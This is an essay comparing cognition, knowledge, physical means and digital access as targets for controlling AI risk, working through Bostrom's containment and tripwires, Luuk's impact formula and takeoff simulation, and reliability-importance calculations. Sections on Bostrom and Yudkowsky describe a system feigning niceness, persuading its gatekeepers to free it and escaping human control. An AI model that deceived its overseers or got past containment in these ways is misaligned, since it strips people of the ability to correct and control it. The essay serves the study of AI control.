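# Cognitive, Informational and Physical Capabilities as Targets for Controlling AI Risk

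## The three classes of capability and what it means to control one

Capability control means trying to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer by limiting what an AI system, or a person using one, can do. It is distinct from trying to give a system good goals. A developer can limit what a model knows by keeping certain virology papers out of its training data. A government can limit how well AI systems think by restricting sales of advanced chips. A company can limit its software's means of acting by requiring an employee to approve every payment the software proposes. Opinions differ on which of these makes the best target. One proposal puts thinking first, because nearly every dangerous act requires some thought.

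Baking bread to order is a harmless task that uses all three classes of capability. Cognitive capability is the ability to process information, as in reasoning, planning, learning and predicting what others will do. A baker who has promised a customer a rye loaf by noon uses it to work out when to start, notice that dough rises slowly in a cold kitchen, and guess whether the customer would accept wheat bread if the rye fails. Informational capability is the knowledge a system holds or can reach, such as the baker's recipe. An AI model holds knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and may reach more through documents, databases and search. Physical capability is the ability to change the material world, as the baker does with hands and an oven. AI systems get it through robots, laboratory equipment, or people who carry out instructions.

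The classes overlap a little, even in a bakery. An experienced baker can feel when dough is ready but could not write down how. This is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put in writing. It is knowledge, but usually only people with trained hands have it.

A prerequisite is something without which nobody can complete a task. For a loaf of bread, flour, heat and a plan are each prerequisites. The bottleneck is the prerequisite that is currently hardest to meet and so limits the chance of success most. In a flat with a shelf of cookbooks and no oven, it is the oven. A checkpoint is a step at which someone else must approve an action or supply something before it can continue, as when a mill sells flour only to registered bakeries. Uplift is the increase in a person's success at a task from an AI system's help. If one novice in ten bakes an edible loaf alone, and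 four in ten do with a chatbot, the uplift is thirty percentage points.

### Where the division came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about AI far more capable than people. He described the developer's predicament as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for hiring someone whose interests differ from yours and whose work you cannot fully check. Employers can adjust pay or tighten oversight as they go, but Bostrom thought the developer of a superintelligent system might get no second chance, so the safeguards had to come first. He divided them into "motivation selection" methods, which shape the system's goals, and capability control.

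The legal philosopher John Danaher reviewed the capability controls in a 2014 commentary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Physical containment puts the system in a box and removes robotic arms and anything else it could use to get out. Even a bare computer might send radio signals by moving electrons around its circuits, so the box may have to be a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Informational containment restricts what flows in and out. At the extreme, the system receives typed questions and may answer only yes or no. "Stunting" weakens the system itself by giving it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data.

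These are types of safeguard, and they match the three classes of capability only loosely. Informational containment blocks information going into and out of a system, so the system loses its means of acting on other computers as well as its sources. Limits on data are classed as stunting, which Danaher noticed overlaps with informational containment. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide that an online reading group used in December 2014, also classes limits on information as stunting. In the discussion below it, one reader listed intellectual faculties, access to information, processing speed, memory, sensory input and output channels as separate things to limit.

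Danaher also described three parts of an AI system: a sensor that takes in information, a processor that transforms it, and an actuator that acts in response. Danaher reasoned that a system with high intelligence, the right information and a wide array of actuators would have the power to threaten humanity, so limiting its information and actions might contain the threat. That inference has a gap, because the premise lists conditions that are together sufficient for a threat, but containment works only if each is also necessary. A system with a great deal of one may still pose a threat with little of another.

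Bostrom had sorted safeguards against a superintelligence. *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, made the division more general by breaking every task into knowledge, physical capabilities and cognitive capabilities. This makes the scheme usable for an ordinary chatbot or for a person with a chatbot. The post recommends starting with cognition, arguing that knowledge alone is inert, physical capabilities are fairly easy to control, and nearly all risks require cognition. Its author had the idea while attending MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, spent at most an hour writing it up, and asked readers to look for flaws. The post is a sketch and does not test whether the three components cover every task.

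### Digital access, the missing element

The three classes do not quite cover every capability. Suppose a bakery's AI system pays a miller's invoice. It needs some judgment to see that the invoice is genuine, and some information, such as the miller's account number. The payment involves no robot. It does move electrons, but so does composing a limerick, and a definition of "physical" that includes limericks is too broad to be useful. The system can pay, rather than only describe paying, because the bank accepts its instructions. The same goes for a system that deletes a database or changes the settings on a server.

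Danaher's term "actuators" included digital actions, such as showing text on a screen or buying and selling shares. Replacing it with "physical capabilities" left these actions out. They are covered again by adding digital access, which means the tools, network connections, credentials and permissions that let a system act on other software.

Access should be treated separately from information, as a password shows. A system may retain the password as information indefinitely, but once the bank cancels it, the system can no longer use it to reach the account. The distinction is less clear for search. What a system reads through a search engine counts as informational capability, while the connection that carries the query is digital access, and closing the connection removes both. A system can also use access to gain the other classes of capability. With a working payment account, it could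 hire a courier (physical capability, on the definition above), subscribe to a database, or rent more computing power to run on.

Other classifications draw these lines elsewhere, so "capability" may include skill with a robot arm in one and exclude it in another. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapted a method that engineers use to estimate the chance of accidents at nuclear plants. They separate a system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its "affordances" (the inputs, configuration and surroundings that let it function and interact) and the domains where harm occurs. Unlike the scheme here, the full list in PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* places physical actuation and the use of software tools under capabilities, next to reasoning, while tool accessibility and access control fall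 under affordances. General knowledge is also a capability in that list, and domain knowledge covers high-risk fields such as the life sciences. *Capability Risks*, a list from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, has cognitive (such as choosing a tool), interaction (such as making a payment or operating a computer) and operational (such as running code or managing a system) classes. These interaction and operational examples would all be digital access here, and the list has no class for knowledge or for machinery. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, sort the claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, rather than the parts of the system. They separate claims about capabilities from claims about constraints, but expect some overlap.

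### Monitoring, restricting and permitting

Monitoring a capability means finding out who or what has it, and how much, through tests, logs, inspections or reports. Restricting it means reducing it or blocking its use. For example, a landlord worried about a tenant's bakery can monitor it by reading the gas meter or restrict it by locking the oven.

Bostrom's "tripwires" combine the two: developers monitor a system and shut the project down if it crosses a line. In Danaher's account, the line may be a behavior, such as an attempt to send a radio signal out of the box; an ability, which developers check for with regular tests; or a suspicious change in the system's internal processing. Detectors around the box monitor the system's means of reaching the outside world, whereas ability tests can measure cognition or knowledge. All tripwires depend on somebody being willing to act on the alarm,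 and Bostrom worried that developers would grow impatient with ones that kept halting their work. Monitoring a capability may be worthwhile even if nobody knows how to restrict it, so an argument for monitoring cognition closely is not necessarily an argument for limiting it.

Restricting what a model *can* do also differs from restricting what people *allow* it to do. Data filtering restricts ability, because developers remove chosen material from the training data so that the model does not learn it. Training a smaller model also restricts ability. A spending cap, or a rule that a person must approve each transfer, restricts permission. The model is unchanged and could make the transfer if someone lifted the rule. Training a model to refuse certain requests fits neither category well. The model keeps the ability, but the developer has changed its inclinations, which Bostrom calls motivation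 selection.

Permissions hold only where the person who sets them also runs the model. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, so whoever downloads it decides what it is permitted to do. Only the limits built into the model itself remain after download, and retraining can remove them.

One clear advantage of permissions is that people write them down in advance. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and that further training, prompting and the software around a model can all shift its behavior. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore rests heavily on tests that failed to bring the ability out. But someone can check a claim that a model has no bank credentials by reading the list of its credentials, though that list may be incomplete.

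Developers can restrict each class by changing the model or by limiting what it is permitted to do, though the balance differs by class. They can limit cognition by training a weaker model or capping how long a strong one may run, and information by filtering the training data or blocking access to search. Digital access depends almost entirely on permissions, since the only part of it inside the model is skill with software, which consists of cognition and knowledge.

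### Five questions for comparing the classes

The case for targeting cognition depends on how many routes to harm require it, so showing that it is necessary for one route is not enough. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system that combines advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. Together these could enable sophisticated attack planning that no subset of them would allow. If so, removing any one of the three would close that route. Cognition would stand out only if many routes required it but not the others.

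Suppose a route to harm needs judgment, knowledge and access, and an attacker's chances of having enough of each are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. If these chances are independent, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 3.6%. Halving any one of them halves the result, so a restriction can work without targeting the bottleneck, which here is access. But a failure of control would do the most damage at the bottleneck. If the chance of adequate judgment rises from 0.9 to 1, the chance of success rises only to 4%, whereas if the chance of access rises from 0.05 to 0.5, it rises to 36%. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a similar exercise, which they call bottleneck analysis, in which assessors take one aspect of a system at a time, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible if that aspect reaches its highest plausible level.

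The numbers also differ between attackers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the distance to harm as a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, AI supplies others, and the remaining gap is whatever the actor still lacks. A trained chemist without a laboratory and a laboratory technician without a plan have different gaps, and the same model may close one but not the other.

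Capabilities differ in how visible they are. An oven is large and shows up on the gas bill, a recipe fits in a pocket, and good judgment may not show until the baking starts. For AI, visibility covers whether outsiders can detect a capability, whether they can measure it before anyone uses it, and whether the system or its owner could hide it.

Capabilities differ in how durably anyone can restrict them. Nobody can recall a recipe once it is in print. A bank can cancel a credential in seconds, though a careless employee can issue a new one nearly as fast. *Superintelligence 13* raises the worry that capability control only delays the problem, because a less careful developer's unrestricted system may overtake the restricted one. Its notes compare such methods to slowing down AI research, in that they help while people look for something better.

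Restricting a capability affects legitimate users too, just as restricting flour would mostly affect people who want to make bread. Bostrom expected even physical containment to make a system less useful, and thought some sponsors and developers would not tolerate the loss. How much legitimate users lose depends on how widely their work relies on the capability. This makes cognition particularly awkward to restrict, because hospitals and bakeries use the same planning abilities as attackers.

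Control over a capability depends partly on what can substitute for it. A system without robot arms, for example, can send instructions to someone who has arms. Substitution makes the multiplication above inaccurate, because the chances are no longer independent when more of one capability can make up for less of another. Bostrom suspected that a sufficiently intelligent system could make up for missing information by reasoning, inferring much of what its developers had withheld. He also suspected that it might make up for missing access by persuasion, tricking the people who carry messages in and out of its box into letting it go.

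## The argument that cognition should be the first target

*A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities* argues for starting with cognition on the grounds that knowledge alone has no effect, people can monitor and control physical capabilities fairly easily, and nearly all risks require cognition. It concludes that cognitive capabilities deserve special attention and proposes mapping combinations of them to the harms they could enable.

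"Special attention" could mean monitoring or restriction, and the post describes uses for both. Developers could test models for worrying combinations of abilities and set thresholds that give early warning. They could also look for abilities that can be kept weak during training without making the model worse at its intended work.

### Testing the premises

Cognition and knowledge are both inert alone, so inertness does not distinguish them. A recipe cannot produce bread by itself, and neither can a brilliant planner with no facts about dough, no hands and no telephone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that even superhuman performance on cognitive tasks does not establish danger, because the consequences depend on a system's resources, on the authority people delegate to it, and on whether anyone acts on its outputs. Knowledge is also rarely alone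 in practice, because once someone publishes a recipe, billions of people can supply the thinking needed to use it.

The post gives no evidence for its premise about physical capabilities, and by itself the premise supports targeting those capabilities rather than cognition. If a harm requires an oven and ovens are easy to lock, that is a good reason to lock the ovens. The premise favors cognition only with a further claim, such as that the authorities already control machinery well, so additional effort would do more good elsewhere, or that many harms need no machinery. Sienicki and Sienicki support the second claim when they describe a robotic body as only one channel of influence, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organizations and human operators. The premise is also less convincing for people who carry out instructions, because they count as physical capability but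 are much harder to inspect than ovens.

The remaining premise is that nearly every harm requires cognition. This is probably true of cognition as a class, but developers can only measure or weaken particular abilities. The post's author admits that it is difficult to tell which cognitive capabilities are strictly necessary for a given task, especially a dangerous one. For example, a burglar can get into a building by planning carefully or by trying every door. Nearly every harm could therefore require some cognition even if no single cognitive ability is necessary for most harms.

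### Why a prerequisite need not be the best target

Even if a harm requires cognition, that does not make cognition a better target than the harm's other requirements. In the invented attack described earlier, with physical means in place of access, the attacker has independent chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05 of having adequate cognition, knowledge and physical means, so the attack has a 0.036 chance of success. Halving any one of the three chances lowers this to 0.018, and reducing any one to zero prevents the attack.

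Reliability engineers can rank the parts of such a system by Birnbaum importance, which is the change in the whole system's chance of working per unit change in one component's chance of working. The statistician Zygmunt Birnbaum proposed the measure in the late 1960s. Engineers normally use it to help keep a machine running, but here the system is the attack and the aim is to make it fail.

For components that fail independently, *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to calculate: the system's chance of working if the component certainly works, minus its chance if the component certainly fails. For cognition this is 1 × 0.8 × 0.05 − 0, or 0.04. For knowledge it is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045, and for physical means it is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Raising the probability of having the physical means by one percentage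 point therefore adds 0.72 points to the chance of harm, whereas the same increase for cognition adds 0.04. By this measure physical means, the bottleneck, matter most and cognition matters least. In any system that needs all its components, the least reliable one has the highest Birnbaum importance, as *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) illustrates.

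However, Birnbaum importance compares changes of equal size, and a regulator may not be able to make equal changes. Physical means could fall by at most 0.05, its present value. In a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) separated a safety feature's importance in reducing risk further from its importance in keeping risk at its present level. In the attack, the three factors tie on the first measure, but physical means ranks far above the others on the second, because the chance of harm would rise to 0.72, twenty times its present level, if physical means became certain. The bottleneck is therefore a good factor to monitor, though not necessarily the best one to reduce.

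### Two routes to the same harm

The comparison changes if the attacker also has a second, digital route to the same harm, which requires digital access instead of physical means. Suppose the attacker has a 0.1 chance of getting that access. The attacker now needs cognition, knowledge, and either digital access or physical means. The chance of having at least one of the last two is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95), or 0.145. Multiplying this by the chances of the other two requirements, 0.9 and 0.8, gives a total chance of harm of 0.104. The table gives the new total when one factor changes and the others stay fixed.

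| Factor | Chance now | Total if halved | Total if removed | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 0.9 | 0.052 | 0 | 0.116 |
| Knowledge | 0.8 | 0.052 | 0 | 0.131 |
| Digital access | 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.720 |
| Physical means | 0.05 | 0.088 | 0.072 | 0.720 |

Blocking the physical route completely leaves the attacker a 0.072 chance of success, because the network route is still open. Halving cognition leaves a 0.052 chance, because both routes rely on it. This is the best argument for targeting cognition, and it does not depend much on the invented numbers. Halving something that every route needs always halves the total, whereas the benefit of blocking one route depends on how likely the others are to succeed. The argument also applies to routes that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they need cognition too.

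The argument still does not show that cognition is always the best target. Blocking the digital route leaves a total of only 0.036, less than halving cognition does, so closing the likeliest route can do more than weakening a factor both routes share. Knowledge also does as well as cognition in the "halved" column, because the example unrealistically lets both routes use the same knowledge. An expert in computer networks may know nothing about laboratory work. If each route has its own body of knowledge, with an independent chance of 0.8, the total is 0.105. Halving the knowledge for the digital route then leaves 0.071, halving the knowledge for the physical route leaves 0.089, and halving cognition leaves 0.053. Cognition does better than knowledge here because it is more general.

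Nobody knows the real chances, but part of the comparison can be made without them. Szajowski and Średnicka describe structural importance measures, which engineers use when they know how a system's parts connect but not how reliable the parts are. One such measure counts how often a component makes the difference between success and failure. In the two-route example with shared knowledge, the other three factors have eight possible combinations of present and absent. Cognition makes the difference in three of them, where knowledge is present along with access, physical means or both. Physical means makes the difference in only one, where cognition and knowledge are present but access is not.

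But a factor's score on this measure depends on who draws the diagram. Sienicki and Sienicki describe four pathways to catastrophe: an AI system pursuing the wrong objectives by itself, people misusing a system, organizational failure, and competition that pushes developers to deploy systems too soon. Capability appears in their outlines of all four, but so do external access and weak safeguards. Access would therefore tie with capability in a count of pathways. That tie is uncertain, because Sienicki and Sienicki say that their outlines are incomplete and that a system without tools can still do harm through people who act on its text.

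They also object to multiplying factors in general, because a zero anywhere makes the whole risk zero, and they think that assumption needs a separate justification for each pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues worry that, although engineers can diagram a power grid and combine the failure rates of its parts, an AI system may find a route missing from the diagram. They recommend estimating risks in broad bands, such as factors of ten, instead of exact probabilities. The decimals above are therefore useful only for following the logic, not as forecasts. Even in the nuclear industry, where the diagrams are much better, NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* warns that different measures give different insights, and a panel of experts makes the final decision about which parts are important.

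### Whether cognition can obtain the rest

So far we have treated the factors as independent, which may understate the importance of cognition. A good thinker can look for missing knowledge, persuade people to grant access, and earn the money to hire help, so cognition may also contribute to the other factors.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general case in a 2006 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (published in 2008). He argued that people underrate intelligence because the word makes them compare a clever professor with an ordinary person, when the relevant comparison is between humans and other species. Social skill, musical talent and leadership all come from the brain, and chimpanzees lack the intelligence to run a company. Guns and money are also products of intelligence, and Yudkowsky wrote that calling intelligence no match for a gun treats guns "as if guns had grown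 on trees." Early humans had poor claws and teeth, and an observer would have had no reason to expect that their descendants would one day drive tanks.

The comparison with early humans is good evidence that cognition can eventually produce physical power, but weaker evidence about how quickly one system could do so. Humans had hands throughout, and still needed many generations of accumulated knowledge to get from spears to tanks. A genius working alone without that knowledge would not build a tank. An AI system, however, would not have to start from nothing, because tanks, banks and delivery companies already exist. It would only need to persuade, pay or trick the people who control them. The comparison may therefore overstate how long an AI system would take to gain physical power, and it is little evidence of how well those people would resist.

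Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that a system will do something because it could, which he called the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake." A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but nobody should expect one unless the system has a reason to bake it. The same caution applies to the chances above, which all assume that somebody, or some system, is trying to cause the harm.

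Bostrom described how an AI system might use its existing abilities to gain new ones. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group text, outlines the scenario, in which the system develops its missing "superpowers," makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes from human control if it needs to. Bostrom thought great strength in only a few narrow areas could be enough to take over much of the accessible universe. But that threshold applies to an agent that is patient, careful about catastrophic risks, internally coordinated, and unopposed. A real system would have opponents from the start, including people who can cancel its credentials.

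Bostrom's doubts about withholding information are more directly useful for choosing a target. Danaher's IEET commentary gives the example of a system that receives only facts about peptide chemistry, the study of short chains of amino acids. Bostrom thought this restriction could fail in several ways. The facts might imply others that the developers had not noticed, or bear on other fields in ways that nobody yet understands. A sufficiently intelligent system might also work out a good deal by reasoning alone.

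*That Alien Message*, a short story by Yudkowsky, illustrates how much might be inferred from very little data. Humanity receives a message as a series of bright and dim signals. The second group of 32 signals differs from the first in only seven places, and the third differs from the second in only nine. From these 96 signals, readers of the message conclude that the sender has not compressed it efficiently, and guess that it begins with instructions for decoding the rest. The story is fiction, so it does not show how often a real system would make such inferences.

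However intelligent a system is, it can infer only what its data or logic imply. It may well be able to infer from chemistry textbooks that humans get sick and make medicines, but not the randomly generated password to a particular company's server. Greater intelligence therefore weakens restrictions on general scientific knowledge more than restrictions on arbitrary secrets.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University was more hopeful about information control in a 2015 technical report, which proposes separating a system's ability to learn from what it knows. Developers would first compress the learning system into the smallest possible implementation, leaving little room for facts. They would then meter the information it receives while learning a task, and restore an earlier saved copy afterwards so that it would not retain what it had learned. This answers part of Bostrom's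 objection, because a system that is repeatedly reset has fewer facts to combine. It does not help if a single task supplies enough information for a dangerous inference.

In the two-route example, an extra percentage point of digital access adds about 0.68 points to the chance of harm, while an extra point of cognition adds only about 0.12. These figures assume that the factors are independent. If each extra point of cognition also brings half a point of access, because a better thinker finds more unlocked accounts and persuades more employees, it adds 0.12 + (0.5 × 0.68), or about 0.46 points, nearly four times as much. If cognition brings no extra access, for example because a bank refuses unapproved transfers however clever the request, the figure stays at 0.12.

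Much of the disagreement about cognition is over whether intelligence can get past almost any barrier. People who expect that it can should want to limit intelligence itself. Others think well-designed barriers hold no matter how clever a request is, so they can focus on building those barriers.

### Objections from misuse, authority and cost

Some harms need very little intelligence. A simple recipe can let a careless person poison a bakery's customers, and a crude program that controls a dam can flood a valley by following a bad rule. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system with fairly limited cognitive abilities can have major consequences if it is widely deployed or given a critical role. Many copies of the same system may make the same mistake at once, and in a vulnerable network, a single action may start a series of failures that continues without further action by the AI.

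A defender of the cognition-first view can reply that even these cases involve some cognition, since somebody has to read the recipe and the program at the dam has to process a sensor reading. This reply keeps the premise true but makes it less useful. If a harm needs only as much cognition as a thermostat has, no realistic limit on AI will reduce the available cognition below that amount. The better reply is to concede these cases and claim only that more sophisticated harms need more cognition. That claim still covers many possible routes to harm, though fewer than "nearly all."

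When a person misuses AI, however, the chance of harm depends on the combined judgment of the person and the system. Suppose the person has adequate judgment with a chance of 0.6, and the AI independently supplies it with a chance of 0.75. The chance that at least one of them does is 0.9, as in the earlier example. Halving the AI's contribution reduces this combined chance only to 0.75, and the chance of harm falls from 0.104 to 0.087, rather than to 0.052. Even removing the AI's contribution completely leaves a 0.070 chance of harm, about the same as halving digital access would.

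Human thinking can only partly substitute for an AI's, however. A competent criminal can plan one fraud but may not have time to talk to ten thousand victims at once, and few people can reason as well as a top specialist. An AI system acting without human direction also has no person to think for it. So the case for limiting AI's cognition is stronger for autonomous systems, very large-scale harms, and plans that need rare expertise. It is weaker where the attacker could have planned everything alone and mainly lacks a tool or a password.

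Even where cognition is the right target in principle, limiting it can hurt legitimate users, who need the same reasoning as attackers. Bostrom argued that developers who stunt a system too much get another piece of dumb software, while those who stunt it too little get a system that can overcome its handicaps. His argument only partly supports targeting cognition first, because it suggests that cognition is powerful enough to undermine limits on information but is hard to limit by the right amount. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that developers can improve safety by changing how they deploy a model as well as by changing the model itself. Restricting access, limiting what systems may execute, and having people review actions may reduce particular risks while leaving the system's useful reasoning intact. They add that greater capability may strengthen safeguards, in which case limiting it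 could reduce safety as well as usefulness.

Monitoring avoids most of this drawback, since testing a model's reasoning does not make it worse. The post's author also hopes that developers can weaken selected abilities and keep the rest, but gives no example of an ability that is important for causing harm and unnecessary for ordinary work. Readers of *Superintelligence 13* debated a possible candidate, programming, in 2014. One proposed preventing an AI system from learning structured programming languages so that it could not improve itself or break into computers. Another replied that understanding structure is probably integral to general intelligence, and that the system might build an improved version of itself in its own memory without touching its original code. Even if the ban worked, it would take a great deal away from legitimate users today, because programming is one of the main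 uses of AI. A cap on computing power would avoid having to choose which abilities to remove, but it would weaken useful abilities along with dangerous ones.

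## The argument, and a simulation, for restricting access and knowledge first

Limiting an AI system's cognition can hurt ordinary users, so some researchers would instead restrict what it can do and find out. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues for this with a formula, a chain of conditions for catastrophe and a computer simulation. The slowness of experiments is central to the argument. Hendrik Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer, where even a brilliant idea may take years to reach a clinical trial.

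### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk defines intelligence narrowly, as skill in choosing which hypotheses to test. If two systems with the same knowledge and computing budget each produce a ranked list of hypotheses, the more intelligent system is the one whose hypotheses pass more of their tests, with extra credit for ranking good ones near the top. Knowledge is the relevant information a system can read with its initial access. Control is the set of actions it can carry out given its permissions, tools, physical reach and institutional authority, so it combines digital access with physical capability.

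Each gets a score from 0 to 1, written I, K and C. Luuk then writes a system's impact on the world as:

Impact = IKC + KC + C

The term IKC represents new discoveries, which need all three. KC represents known procedures, as when an untalented baker follows a good recipe in a working kitchen. C represents what a system can do with no understanding, like a toddler who can reach the oven dial. Luuk's own example is that leaders of ordinary ability who inherit an autocratic state can do enormous harm because they control its budgets, officials and coercive institutions.

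The formula rests on four assumptions: intelligence achieves little without relevant knowledge, knowledge achieves almost nothing without some means of acting, control can have effects without understanding, and procedures can substitute for intelligence. Luuk supports the first by asking why Archimedes did not discover relativity. Archimedes was probably as clever as Einstein but lacked algebraic notation, detailed observations of the planets, and the results of later experiments with light.

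These assumptions largely determine which capability to restrict first. Because the formula equals C(1 + K + IK), halving control always halves the impact. Suppose an attacker scores 0.9 for intelligence, 0.8 for knowledge and 0.05 for control, as in the invented attack above. The impact is 0.036 + 0.04 + 0.05, or 0.126. Halving control lowers it to 0.063, halving knowledge to 0.088, and halving intelligence only to 0.108. If impact were simply IKC, all three reductions would be equal, so the ranking comes from the two terms Luuk added, KC and C, not from evidence about real systems.

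Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a calibrated law, and acknowledges that other formulas would fit the assumptions. For example, if discoveries mattered ten times as much, the formula would be 10IKC + KC + C. The attacker's impact would then be 0.45, and halving intelligence would cut it by 40%, compared with 50% for halving control. As long as nothing can happen without control, it comes first whatever the weights. The gap between control and intelligence depends on the weights, which nobody has measured.

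The definitions also favor control, because Luuk counts breaking into a database as a gain in control even when the system does it by ingenuity. Luuk's list of safeguards includes social engineering (tricking people into granting access) as a path from intelligence to control, but the formula has no term for that path. It could matter a great deal. In the earlier two-route example, the importance of cognition nearly quadrupled once each extra point of cognition also brought half a point of access.

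### Conditions for a fast catastrophe

Luuk developed the formula to examine "fast takeoff," the idea that a superintelligent system could gain overwhelming power within days or weeks of its creation. Luuk breaks this scenario into six conditions:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has the critical knowledge already or still lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it gets the rest quickly.
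4. It quickly turns its knowledge into enough control to cause a catastrophe.
5. That knowledge and control together make it competent to cause one.
6. It quickly uses this competence to do so.

Together, these conditions are sufficient for a fast catastrophe, but Luuk does not think every catastrophe requires them. A system could cause one by accident or over several years, so stopping a fast takeoff would not rule out a slower catastrophe.

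Luuk expects the third condition to fail wherever the missing knowledge has to come from physical experiments. Chemists estimate there are about 10³³ drug-like molecules. A good thinker can pick better candidates, but making each one still takes days or weeks, testing it for toxicity then takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years after that. Running experiments in parallel gets more of them done, but it does not shorten any single experiment, and some cannot start until others have finished.

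This is a good reason to doubt that a system could invent a new physical technology in a weekend. It is a weaker reason to expect a delay of years, because drug companies spend much of their time showing that a product is safe and effective in people, which an attacker would not have to do.

Bostrom suspects that a superintelligence could make up for missing information by reasoning, but Luuk replies that even brilliant predictions need confirmation. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Luuk accepts that mathematics is an exception, but notes that a theorem gives no one physical control until someone uses it to build something.

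### How much intelligence can speed up a search

Luuk also calculates how much faster a more intelligent system would make discoveries. For example, a baker trying to improve a loaf might pick the best available idea, which always works, with probability b. Otherwise, the baker picks an idea at random, which works with probability r, the share of all ideas that work. Each trial loaf therefore has a probability of b + (1 − b)r of being an improvement, and the average number of loaves needed is 1 divided by this probability.

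Now compare a very good chooser, with probability b1, and an ordinary one, with probability b2. If every trial takes the same time, the good chooser is faster by a factor of:

M = (b1 + (1 − b1)r) / (b2 + (1 − b2)r)

Let b1 be 0.9 and b2 be 0.1. If half of all ideas work, M is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. If one in ten works, it is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8, and if one in a hundred works, it is 0.901/0.109, or about 8.3. As r approaches zero, M approaches b1/b2, which is 9.

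Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. Intelligence hardly helps if most ideas work, and if few do, it helps a lot but the system still has to wait for each test. A ninefold speed-up of a 90-year search, for example, still leaves ten years of work.

The ceiling of 9 is a poor guide to real intelligence because it depends entirely on the value chosen for the ordinary chooser. With b2 at 0.1, this chooser finds the best idea one time in ten even if only one idea in a billion works. Real people presumably do worse on harder problems. If b2 fell to 0.001, the ceiling would be 900, and for someone who guesses at random there is no ceiling. Luuk's claim that the limit does not depend on the problem's difficulty holds only if difficulty does not change b.

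### The simulation

To test the argument, Luuk simulated a system that makes discoveries one at a time. The simulation resembles a recipe with 100 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to add more salt or let the dough rise overnight. The effect of each choice depends on several others, just as the effect of more salt depends on how long the dough rises. Some choices become available only after the system has made other discoveries. Most scenarios also include ideas that never improve anything.

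At each step, the system tests one idea, chosen as in the formula for M, and keeps it if it helps. Time is measured up to the last improvement. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. Two scenarios, one digital and one physical, add checkpoints to ten of the choices that the largest number of other discoveries depend on. Testing one of these choices takes 20 times as long as usual in the digital scenario and five times as long in the physical one.

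Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence (b = 0.0009, 0.009, 0.1, 0.9 and 1), for 3,000 runs in total. The table compares the levels Luuk calls regular (0.1) and superintelligent (0.9).

| Scenario | Knowledge at start | Duds per real idea | Time, regular | Time, superintelligent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
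| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with checkpoints | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with checkpoints | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The speed-ups ranged from 1.8 to 8.9, all below the ceiling of 9. Larger gaps in intelligence produced larger speed-ups. In the physical scenario without checkpoints, the superintelligent system was 82 times as fast as the least intelligent one, although the ceiling for that pair is 1,000. A perfect chooser, with b equal to 1, was at most 12% faster than the superintelligent system.

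The perfect chooser needed 902 units of time in the physical scenario and 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk concludes from this that slow experiments limit even a perfect mind. But the systems made only about nine to twelve discoveries per run, and Luuk had set each physical test to take 100 times as long as a digital one. Nine tests at 100 units each take 900 units, so the result illustrates the assumption about test times well but is not independent evidence for it.

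### Whether checkpoints and ignorance slow a system down

When Luuk added checkpoints to the digital scenario, the superintelligent system's advantage fell from 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk concludes that checkpoints disproportionately burden the most intelligent systems, which otherwise waste little time. This is correct in relative terms, since the superintelligent system took 4.9 times as long as before and the regular one only 1.6 times as long. In absolute terms, however, checkpoints delayed the superintelligent system less, by 41 units compared with 56 for the regular one. The superintelligent system also finished sooner with checkpoints than the regular system did without them. People trying to stop an attack need time to respond, so the absolute delay probably matters more to them than the ratio.

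Lowering intelligence caused a longer delay than adding checkpoints. In the digital scenario without checkpoints, going from superintelligent to regular added 80 units, about twice as much as adding checkpoints to the superintelligent system. In the physical scenario, it added 7,774 units, compared with 867 for checkpoints. Taken at face value, the results support limiting intelligence over adding checkpoints.

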